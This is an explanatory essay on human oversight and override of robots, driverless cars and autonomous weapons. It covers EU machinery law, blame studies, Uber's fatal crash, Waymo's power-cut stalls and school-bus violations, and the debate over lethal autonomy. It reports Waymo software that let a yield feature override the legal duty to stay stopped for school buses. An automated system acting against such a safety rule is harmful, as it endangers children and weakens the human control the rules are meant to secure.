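The amendment also changes which robots Article 14 covers. The AI Act lists product laws in two sections. It applies in full to products covered by Section A, alongside the product law, but hardly at all to those covered by Section B. The European Union has moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so Article 14 won't apply directly to a factory arm or a warehouse robot merely because AI controls its safety. The European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into machinery law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

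Surgical robots are medical devices, which remain in Section A, so Article 14 should apply to them directly. The Commission can still limit Article 14 where medical device law already gives equal protection. Article 14 may or may not apply directly to Louis's robot, depending on whether its manufacturer sells it as a medical device or as a household machine.

The main law on machinery is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks.

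Annex III to the regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a "supervisory function", where relevant. This lets a remote supervisor receive information from the machine and order it to start, stop or move to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor can give these orders only when the machine's working area is visible, directly or through a camera, and its protective devices are working. The information must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and warn of dangers that need intervention. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is inactive.

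The regulation defines supervision as remote and non-permanent, so nobody has to watch all the time. Supervisors therefore rely heavily on the warnings, and one with too many machines may still answer them late. The list of orders is deliberately short and doesn't allow a general takeover through this function, which reduces the harm that a malicious supervisor, or an intruder at the console, could do with it. To steer a robot around a fallen patient, a supervisor would need a separate remote control, for which the annex has other requirements.

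The annex also covers machines whose behaviour evolves, which worried the roboticists in 2006. Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. This requirement is more precise than the 2006 recommendation because it applies even if no one has shown that correct behaviour "is not guaranteed".

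From January 2027 until the Commission's new rules apply, AI-controlled machinery will have to meet these requirements but not Article 14. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) says the amendment creates a mechanism but no immediate new obligations for all machinery. EUROGIP notes that the legislators meant to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, but that the result will depend on what the Commission writes. The Commission could require measured success rates, which Article 14 does not do.

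ISO/IEC TS 8200, published by ISO and the IEC in 2024, gives manufacturers technical guidance on the controllability of automated AI systems, meaning the properties that let a person or another outside agent intervene in how they work. It covers whether the controller can observe the system's state, how control passes from one party to another and what resources that takes, how uncertainty affects the transfer, and how to verify all this. It helps engineers design a handover but does not specify who should have final authority. As a technical specification, it ranks below a full international standard and is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

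### The nearest person takes the blame

A manufacturer can meet every legal requirement and still give the operator an impossible job. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person in an automated system may absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it at that person's expense. She compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver.

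One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Many accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish doesn't deny these mistakes, but like Bainbridge before her, she asks how automation makes such mistakes more likely.

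The best-known case on the road fits her argument less well. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car and supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. US crash investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone.

They also found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, to avoid reacting violently to false alarms, so the car warned Vasquez with only 0.2 seconds left. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to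 one.

The investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but in 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family.

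Vasquez was partly responsible for Herzberg's death. Her whole job was to watch the road, and an attentive driver would probably have seen Herzberg in time. But Uber designed that job decades after psychologists had warned that people do it badly, and then removed the colleague who might have noticed her looking down. The criminal case dealt with Vasquez's conduct that night and barely addressed Uber's decisions.

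### How people divide the blame

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) studied whether people generally judge such crashes this way. In the first study, 786 people in the United States read about an imaginary car with a main driver and a second driver, who monitored the first and could override them. Each driver could be a human or a machine. Each participant read two stories in which a pedestrian died. In one, the main driver made a mistake and the second driver failed to correct it. In the other, the main driver made no mistake, but the second driver wrongly overrode them and swerved into the pedestrian. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how far each had caused the death, both on 100-point scales. The table shows the average of the two ratings.

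| What went wrong | Main driver | Second driver | Rating of the human | Rating of the machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed override | Machine | Human | 73 | 57 |
| Missed override | Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Wrongful override | Machine | Human | 87 | 16 |
| Wrongful override | Human | Machine | 19 | 84 |

After a wrongful override, participants blamed whoever had made the mistake, human or machine. After a missed override, when both the human and the machine had made a mistake, participants blamed the machine less, whichever of them was the main driver. When machines did both jobs, each received a blame score of about 68. Working with a human therefore reduced a machine's blame, even though the machine had behaved the same way. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so different expectations of skill don't explain the gap.

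The published version, by Awad, Levine and co-authors (2020), covers five studies. When the human missed an override, the extra blame they received was about 17 points in each of the first two studies, 4 in the third, 11 in the fourth and 3 in the fifth, which was the largest, with 2,000 participants. In the third study the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, so its result applies more to dilemmas than to plain mistakes. The human received extra blame in all five studies, but the amount varied so much that anyone who quotes the 17 points should also quote the 3.

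Awad and colleagues infer that juries may let manufacturers off too lightly when a human supervisor also made a mistake, and suggest that national safety rules should compensate. They compare this with the years before the 1960s, when American courts blamed crashes on drivers and car makers had little reason to make cars safer in a collision. The inference is plausible but goes well beyond the data. Jurors hear evidence for days, while these participants read a few sentences about an invented crash. Both drivers can also score high, so a lower score for the machine doesn't mean a court would order its maker to pay less.

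Later work is consistent with the first studies. ioplus' *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes they cannot reasonably avoid* reports TU Delft research in which the driver received most of the blame even when he could not reasonably have prevented the crash.

The ratings also suggest that an operator who is unsure and worried about blame may prefer to do nothing. A human supervisor scored 87 for a wrongful override and 73 for a missed one, although the pedestrian died in both cases. Employers can counter this hesitation by reviewing missed interventions as carefully as wrongful ones, and by using the log to establish what the operator could have seen and done in the time available.

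### Evidence before oversight

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, objects to oversight rules themselves. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms, such as those used in decisions about benefits or bail. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and don't reliably tell the two apart.

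Green argues that a rule relying on such oversight can be worse than no rule. It reassures the public, which helps legitimise a flawed system that an agency might otherwise have had to reject. It also shifts responsibility from the people who chose the system to the employee who works with it. Elish describes how someone ends up with the blame after an accident, and Green adds that a law can put a person in that position before any accident happens.

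His alternative reverses the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show, with empirical evidence, that any human oversight it proposes works. The public could then review the case and approve or reject it.

The systems Green studied require a person to judge whether advice about a stranger is fair. Stopping a factory arm before it hits someone doesn't require that judgement, and a good emergency button can work very well. His argument is strongest for overrides that depend on sustained attention or difficult judgement, like those expected of Vasquez or the operator with eighty robots. Most robots also belong to private companies, where there would be no public vote, so an independent assessor or a regulator would have to review the evidence instead.

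Some of this evidence can come only from use, because a clinic can't stage thousands of emergencies before it buys its first robot. If it had to, patients would go without a machine that might be safer than tired nurses lifting by hand. But the clinic can introduce the robot in stages. It might first test twenty operators with dummies and hidden faults, enough to rule out a failure rate above 10%. It could then start with two robots and a nurse within reach of each, and publish the share of needed interventions made in time and the rate of wrongful overrides. It could increase the number of robots per operator only while both measures stay within limits fixed beforehand. If the operators add nothing to the robot's own fallback, the manufacturer should have to justify the robot without them.

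## Driverless cars and unavoidable harm

A remote operator can usually help when a broken-down van blocks a driverless car's lane and the car can get past only by crossing a solid line. An operator can almost never help when a pedestrian and a cyclist are both in the car's path and it cannot avoid hitting one of them. Discussions of driverless cars often conflate these two situations.

### Why the collision leaves no time

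Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h and can brake at 7 metres per second squared, so it needs about 14 metres to stop. If the pedestrian and the cyclist are further away than that, it brakes and hits neither. If they are 10 metres away, it hits one of them at about 26 km/h after just under a second of full braking. The car has to choose between them only when they are within its braking distance, and at this speed anyone inside has at most two seconds before the impact. At 100 km/h the limit is about four seconds, but the car has to commit to a path well before then.

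If a car's brakes work and there is time for a person to decide what it should do, there is normally also time for it to stop. Brake failure can be an exception. A lorry whose brakes fail on a long descent may have a minute before it hits anything, and a person could use that time to intervene.

A recent accident shows how little a remote person can do. On 23 January 2026, a driverless taxi run by Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near her school in Santa Monica. She had minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also claimed, based on its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, a remote agent phoned the emergency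 services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

If Waymo's two speeds are right, a car braking equally hard over the same distance from 15 mph would have stopped before it reached her. The human decision that could have made a difference was therefore to limit speed near schools at arrival time, which someone could have done weeks earlier. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools.

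The van is different because the car can wait behind it with its hazard lights on. An operator then has time to look at the picture, check for oncoming traffic and approve the manoeuvre. But some rule-breaking is as urgent as a collision. If a child runs out and the car can avoid her only by crossing the same solid line, it has to cross at once, using whatever ranking of rules its designers gave it.

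The table applies the procedure from the earlier sections to both cases.

| Step | Pedestrian or cyclist | Solid line behind the van |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the last word | Whoever sets the policy in advance | The remote operator |
| Trigger | No available path avoids both | Going on would break a rule, and waiting is safe |
| Form of override | A lower speed limit wherever people may step out | Prior approval of one proposed manoeuvre |
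| Staffing | Nobody in real time | Enough operators to answer promptly even when many cars ask at once |
| An order that looks wrong | No order can arrive in time | The car refuses if the manoeuvre would endanger anyone |
| Test | Thousands of runs in simulation and on a track | Staged obstructions with real operators, some of them with misleading pictures |

### How long drivers take

A driver sitting in the car avoids the signal delay but still has to stop what they are doing, look up and understand the road. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies of how long this takes in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The mean times averaged about 2.7 seconds and ranged from under one second to almost twenty.

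Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and when a sound or vibration alerted them. They were also faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment and were not holding a device or doing something that needed their eyes. Age had no consistent effect. An owner who is reading messages and has never heard the alert is therefore likely to be slower than average. A more recent meta-analysis of 42 papers, *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time*, sorts these distractions into visual, auditory, motor and mental ones, and using a phone can involve all four.

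Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that these takeover times are averages, so some drivers took much longer, and that collisions occur among these outliers. The meta-analysis also did not measure how well people drove after taking over. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let drivers take control without time pressure, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

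UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, allows for some of this variation. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself but may hand control back to the driver. According to *ALKS*, published by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, the first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h in a single lane, and a later one allows up to 130 km/h and lane changes. When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a transition demand and keeps driving. It must strengthen the warning within four seconds. If the driver has not taken over, the system must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before it starts bringing the car to a stop, though it may start sooner after a severe failure.

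Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time, but some of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers took longer than that, so the car needs the fallback. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds, and the system must be able to drive safely for at least that distance after it requests a takeover. If a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the car to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

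### When the driver's own input would cause the crash

According to the introduction to Regulation 157, which MarkLines reproduces, the driver can override the system "at any time", but the detailed rules set limits. Steering overrides the system only if it exceeds a threshold of force and duration, which prevents accidental overrides. Braking harder than the system also overrides it. However, the system may reduce or suppress the effect of any driver input if it detects that the input creates an imminent risk of collision.

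The car may resist a driver's input only when the input itself creates the danger, as when a driver wakes with a start and pulls the wheel towards a lorry in the next lane. It may not ignore a driver merely because it would have taken another route.

Suppressing a driver's steering still depends on the car's sensors. If they miss a child ahead and falsely detect a lorry alongside, the car may block a driver who rightly swerves to save the child. The regulation permits suppression without requiring it, so a manufacturer has to judge whether drivers steer into real vehicles more often than sensors report vehicles that aren't there. To check that judgement later, the manufacturer needs a record of every suppressed input, even when nothing happened afterwards.

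### Germany's ethics commission

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry and chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, published 20 rules for automated driving. Under these rules, cars should drive defensively to avoid dilemmas, and where harm is unavoidable, they must put human life before animals and property.

The commission held that nobody can fully standardise a genuine dilemma, such as a choice between one life and another, or program an ethically unquestionable answer to it. It reasoned from criminal law, under which a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may find the driver not culpable. The court judges a single past event and considers what that driver could have known. The commission doubted that anyone could turn such judgements into general rules beforehand. A programmer is also not acting in an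 emergency, so the driver's excuse does not obviously extend to the programmer.

The commission prohibited cars from distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, and said that people who help create the risk, such as a car's passengers, must not sacrifice people who have no part in it. But it accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

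These last rules seem to conflict. One way to reconcile them is to distinguish between lowering everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be hurt and selecting an identifiable person to die for others. A car that always brakes hard in its own lane lowers everyone's risk, while one that counts people and turns towards the smaller group comes close to selecting who dies.

A car will do something in a dilemma whether or not anybody has standardised its response. If the commission declines to choose, the car will follow an engineer's default, so regulators should know what that default is. However, a car that brakes in a straight line does not rank the people in front of it, which makes it morally different from one programmed to do so.

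### What the statute fixes and what it leaves to a person

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to permit driverless cars in approved operating areas. Their accident-avoidance system must be designed to avoid and reduce damage. If the system cannot avoid harming one of several legally protected interests, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The statute does not specify whether two lives count for more than one.

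The amendment also created the "technical supervisor", a person who can oversee the car remotely without having to watch it continuously. If the car could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must first enter a minimal-risk condition, stopping in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. It then proposes manoeuvres and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge them. The supervisor may approve one if the data are sufficient and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic.

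When the car is stuck for some other reason, the supervisor, who never steers, can specify a manoeuvre for the car to carry out by itself.

| Situation | Fixed in advance | Left to the supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person or property must suffer | Life comes first | Nothing |
| One person or another must suffer | No weighting by personal features | Nothing |
| The car can pass a van only by crossing a solid line | It stops safely and proposes manoeuvres | Whether to approve one |
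| The supervisor's manoeuvre would endanger someone | The car refuses and stays in, or enters, a minimal-risk condition | What to try instead |
| The car no longer seems reliable | It must be possible to deactivate it at any time | When to deactivate it, although passengers can do so too |
| The connection fails | The car enters a minimal-risk condition | Nothing |

The legislators gave the supervisor only decisions that can wait until the car has stopped. They also let the car refuse an order, which rules out the worst results of a hurried or malicious one. But if the car mistakes a plastic bag for a person, the supervisor cannot simply order it to drive on, and somebody may have to go and collect the car.

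The statute requires the car to request human input with enough time to spare, but it does not specify how many seconds that is or limit how many cars one person may supervise. The scheme also assumes that a car can find somewhere safe to stop and will do little harm while it waits there.

### From a driver in control to no driver

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 international treaty, originally required every moving vehicle to have a driver who could control it at all times.

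Under Article 8(5bis), an amendment that took effect in 2016, a car still needed a driver, but systems that influence driving could satisfy the requirement of control in either of two ways. They could comply with international technical rules for vehicles, or they could allow the driver to override them or switch them off. Regulation 157 later made an override a technical requirement for lane-keeping systems.

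Article 34bis removed that need in 2022. An automated driving system now satisfies the requirement for a driver if it complies with a country's technical rules, any applicable international ones and the country's laws on how such vehicles operate, but only within that country. The convention therefore no longer guarantees that anyone can override a driverless car, so that power has to come from national law, as it does in Germany. The United States, where Waymo operates, never joined the convention.

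Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted technical rules for such cars on 24 June 2026. The rules require a manufacturer to run a safety management system and to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. They cover vehicles ranging from light quadricycles to buses and heavy lorries (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A parallel global technical regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, calls for virtual, track and road tests, and for monitoring after the cars enter service.

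The forum's vote did not bring the rules into force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of draft Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, it will become binding at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Events in San Francisco suggest that a safety case should include measured response times for remote operators.

### The San Francisco power cut

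On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges a spike in confirmation requests and a backlog that delayed its answers. Cars stood still at intersections while they waited.

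Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator the figures. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, though some of these had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. Requests began to exceed their usual level markedly at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at 5:55. (The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, SFCTA, describes over 1,500 robotaxis as stalled, apparently taking the number of stops for the number of cars. It also puts the number of manual retrievals at 63 or more.)

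The city's account is less reassuring. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others obstructed crews going to two fires.

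One of those fires was at the substation, where firefighters had to move a Waymo car shortly after 2:20 p.m. Waymo says the surge in requests came at about 5 p.m., so the backlog does not explain that obstruction. Suspending the service did not clear the cars already in the road, and reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides.

The main fault was the number of requests for help, for which Waymo's management was responsible. The cars could cross dark signals, and neither the company nor the city blames the assistants for giving wrong answers that day. But a single event made hundreds of cars uncertain at once, and a rule from Waymo's early deployment, when it had fewer cars, made each one wait for a person. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety specialist, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the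 cars' software.

The fallback of stopping in the intersection made matters worse. It keeps the car from crossing at the wrong moment, but it is unsafe when the car blocks an ambulance behind it. According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others. An assistant who handled each car separately could release one that had nowhere to go.

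Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in its cars' requests for confirmation at dark traffic signals, which would let managers restrict the service earlier. It can also mark a region as blacked out so that its cars make fewer requests. This second measure is riskier, and Waymo can justify it only by reporting how the cars behave at dark signals without confirmation.

Outsiders cannot yet calculate how many cars each Waymo remote assistant covers, because the company declined to give the city the actual ratio. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time, and that they advise the cars but do not steer them. If all of Waymo's roughly 3,000 cars were on the road, there would be one assistant for every 43. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) found significant differences in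 operators' qualifications and response times across the industry.

### The school buses in Austin

The school-bus cases have more than one cause. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly slowed or stopped for a bus, then drove past while children could still be crossing.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Its software had a feature to keep cars from impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what others would do, and it then determined that some cars were in a school bus's way and should move. The feature overrode the requirement to stay stopped for the bus. Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 affected systems by 17 November and knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. The fault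 was in how the software ranked the two rules, and because it detected no uncertainty, nothing prompted it to request human help.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and both stop arms extended. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Four other vehicles passed the bus before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, as did another vehicle behind it, but nobody was hurt.

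This was a wrongful override, but the assistant only answered a question of fact. The car's designers had let it proceed on that answer alone, even with the stop arms still out. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account does not establish how clear a view the assistant had. The four vehicles that had passed may also have led the assistant to think the bus was no longer loading.

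A better design might have the car compare the expected harm of going with that of waiting. Suppose passing an active school bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly. The car should then go only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the signals are off. If it starts at 50% and an assistant who is wrong one time in a hundred answers "No", it is only 99% sure and should wait. A second, independent assistant who also answered "No" would raise this to about 99.99%. But two people looking at the same blurred picture are not independent, so it may be better for the car to wait until its own sensors detect that the arms have folded.

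Violations continued after the November software fix. By late January, the Austin school district had documented 23, according to Blad, and Atlanta's schools had documented nine. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not yet established how many incidents came from the software and how many from an assistant's answer.

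A simpler override was available throughout, which was to keep Waymo's cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, as the district had asked. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked the company on NHTSA's behalf in November whether it had done so, and the district was still asking for the restriction in January. Waymo would have lost some rides, but nobody would have had to make a quick judgement.

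### Letting passengers set the car's ethics

Besides imposing restrictions, people could exercise control before a journey by choosing how the car should act in an unavoidable crash. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes letting the passenger choose a setting between altruist, which favours other people, and egoist, which favours the passenger, with an impartial setting in the middle.

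The proposal solves the problem of time by having the passenger decide before setting off. It also has a legal motive. In many legal systems, a driver who sacrifices a stranger to save their own life may escape punishment on grounds of necessity, but a manufacturer who programs the same choice in advance is in no danger and has a weaker claim to that defence. The knob would return the decision, and responsibility for it, to the passenger, whose life is at stake.

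The obvious objection to an egoist setting is that it puts other people at risk, which Jane's heart device hardly does. A pedestrian has not agreed to a stranger's setting and cannot see it as the car approaches. The German commission's rule against sacrificing people who had no part in creating the risk would prohibit an egoist setting, whether or not being a passenger counts as a "personal feature" under the statute.

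Selfish settings can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose that in each of ten crashes, the car can kill either its one passenger or two pedestrians. If every passenger chooses the egoist setting, 20 people die. If every car minimises deaths, 10 die. People who walk as often as they ride are safer when every car minimises deaths, but each can reduce their own risk further by switching to the egoist setting while the others do not. Gogoll and Müller (2017) used this structure, a prisoner's dilemma, to argue for a single mandatory setting.

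A regulator could let passengers shift risk only towards themselves. That would protect pedestrians from selfish settings, but a parent who chose the altruist setting would also be accepting more risk for a child in the back seat. Most passengers on a short driverless taxi ride would probably keep the default setting, so the company would be making the ethical choice for them.

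## Armed robots and the decision to use force

Unlike a driverless car, which harms people only when something goes wrong, an armed robot may kill someone while working as its makers intended. The dispute about who decides to use force therefore covers the robot's normal use as well as its failures.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Some people demand that a person authorise each use of force. Others would let the robot start an attack by itself as long as a person can stop it. A third group thinks a commander can exercise enough judgement beforehand by choosing where, when and against what to switch the weapon on.

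Many armed drones are not autonomous in this sense. Paweł Wawrzyński, a Polish AI researcher, told the technology site Spider's Web that remote control is still standard for drones in Ukraine. Germany is paying for 50,000 Ukrainian strike drones whose software tracks a moving target in the last phase of flight. A person first points out the target, and the software only has to find it again in each new frame. To choose a target itself, the software would have to search the whole image for something that fits a pattern.

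An operator's approval can go out of date. Suppose an operator approves an attack on a lorry when the drone is 500 metres away and flying at 25 metres per second. In the 20 seconds before impact, the lorry may stop beside a group of children. If jamming has cut the link, the operator can't call the drone off, so its designers must decide in advance whether it continues or breaks off. Breaking off spares the children, but it lets an enemy defeat the drone with a jammer.

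### Robots and frightened soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for letting robots use force in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). A soldier who is unsure whether an approaching man is armed may shoot to save his own life, but a robot has no life to protect, so it can wait until the man's intentions are clear. It also doesn't feel anger after a friend's death, and it could report crimes that soldiers might conceal.

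Arkin cited a 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq by an army mental health team. About a tenth admitted mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian.

He also pointed out that people under stress fit new information to what they expect. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Some of the crew had reported that it was descending towards the ship, although the ship's system correctly recorded it climbing.

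Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and a leading critic of autonomous weapons, replied that robots cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants. The law defines a civilian mainly as someone who is not a combatant, and no sensor detects that. An attacker must also judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and there is no agreed way to measure either. Better sensors help more with identifying civilians than with making this judgment.

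Arkin's argument also supports less drastic options than an autonomous weapon. If a machine is better than a frightened soldier at recognising an unlawful shot, engineers could let it block the soldier's shot without letting it fire a weapon itself. An unarmed robot could also approach the suspicious man as patiently as an armed one.

Arkin never claimed that existing robots were good enough. He later supported a moratorium until they could comply with the laws of war at least as well as soldiers, but opposed a permanent ban because better robots might save civilian lives. His position is reasonable if compliance is all that matters. People who think a machine should never decide to kill a human being would reject it however well the robot performed.

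### Who could be held responsible

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. His objection doesn't depend on how often robots make mistakes. Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have surrendered, for reasons of its own that nobody programmed. Sparrow considered three candidates for who might be responsible.

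The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could make such choices, and they couldn't predict this one. The commander sent the aircraft out but didn't choose the target, and the more autonomous it is, the less his orders explain what it did. The aircraft can't be meaningfully punished, because it can't suffer. Sparrow compared it to a child soldier, who is too independent for others to control fully but understands too little to bear the responsibility.

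One could hold the commander responsible for taking the risk. A commander who releases an unpredictable weapon in a town full of civilians is reckless, whatever it hits. Sparrow considered this argument but thought it unfair to blame the commander for a choice the machine made. Sparrow's objection seems right if the commander had good reason to trust the weapon, but much less so if he knew it was unreliable.

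Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that regulators could set a tolerable failure rate for military robots, much as society accepts that well-built bridges occasionally collapse. When an engineer has met a proper safety standard, a collapse may be nobody's fault. But people who cross a bridge benefit from it, whereas civilians in an enemy town get nothing in return for the risk.

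Sparrow's argument is strongest against robots that form their own reasons. When a present-day weapon mistakes a tractor for a tank, investigators can often trace the error to the weapon's training data, its testing or the decision to use it near farms. The difficulty is then dividing responsibility among many people, which courts already do, though often badly, after industrial accidents.

### Sharkey's five levels

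Sharkey argued that the phrase "in the loop" hides large differences in what a person does. He distinguished five levels of supervision and judged how well each protects civilians.

| Level | How an attack happens | Sharkey's judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A person deliberates about the target before starting each attack | The ideal |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person has the time and information to deliberate |
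| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable, because of automation bias |
| 4 | A program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects the target and attacks without anyone's involvement | Unacceptable |

His objection to level 4 goes beyond slow reactions. Under the laws of war, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must presume that he is. A veto reverses this presumption because the attack goes ahead unless someone objects. An operator who is still unsure when the time runs out has in effect permitted the attack.

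The usual reply is that some defences can't work at levels 1 to 3. If a missile is ten seconds from a ship, a gun that waits for an officer to deliberate may fire too late. For this reason, navies have had guns with automatic modes for decades. The reply is convincing for guns that shoot at missiles over open sea, where there are few civilians, but it doesn't justify letting a robot hunt people in a town.

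American diplomats have raised a different objection, that a person can control a weapon without exercising judgement. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US statement that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little judgement, if any. The US delegation added that people can also carry out their judgement through automation. Sharkey could accept the first point, since he makes the same complaint about level 3. He and the diplomats differ over whether careful design and testing can replace deliberation about each target.

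### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin proposed to build restraint into the robot with an ethical governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. It works as follows:

1. Before the mission, people write constraints based on the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Some are prohibitions, such as "do not attack a cemetery". Others are obligations, such as "attack enemy tanks in this zone".
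2. The robot proposes an attack. Its sensors supply evidence about what the target is, where it is and how certain the identification is.
3. The governor checks the prohibitions. If the attack would violate even one, it refuses.
4. It checks whether at least one obligation calls for the attack. If none does, it refuses.
5. It compares the available weapons, aiming patterns and firing positions to find one likely to destroy the target with acceptable harm to civilians. It accepts more harm for a more important target. If nothing meets the limit, it refuses.
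6. If the attack passes every check, the governor gives permission to fire, which the operator can withdraw.

The fourth step matters because the lack of a rule against an attack does not give the robot permission to make it. If the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee a situation, the robot should hold its fire.

Arkin and his colleagues tested the governor in simulation on scenes modelled on real ones. In 2006, US forces used a drone to watch a large gathering of suspected Taliban fighters but didn't attack because the fighters were at a cemetery. In a similar simulated scene, the governor withheld permission to fire.

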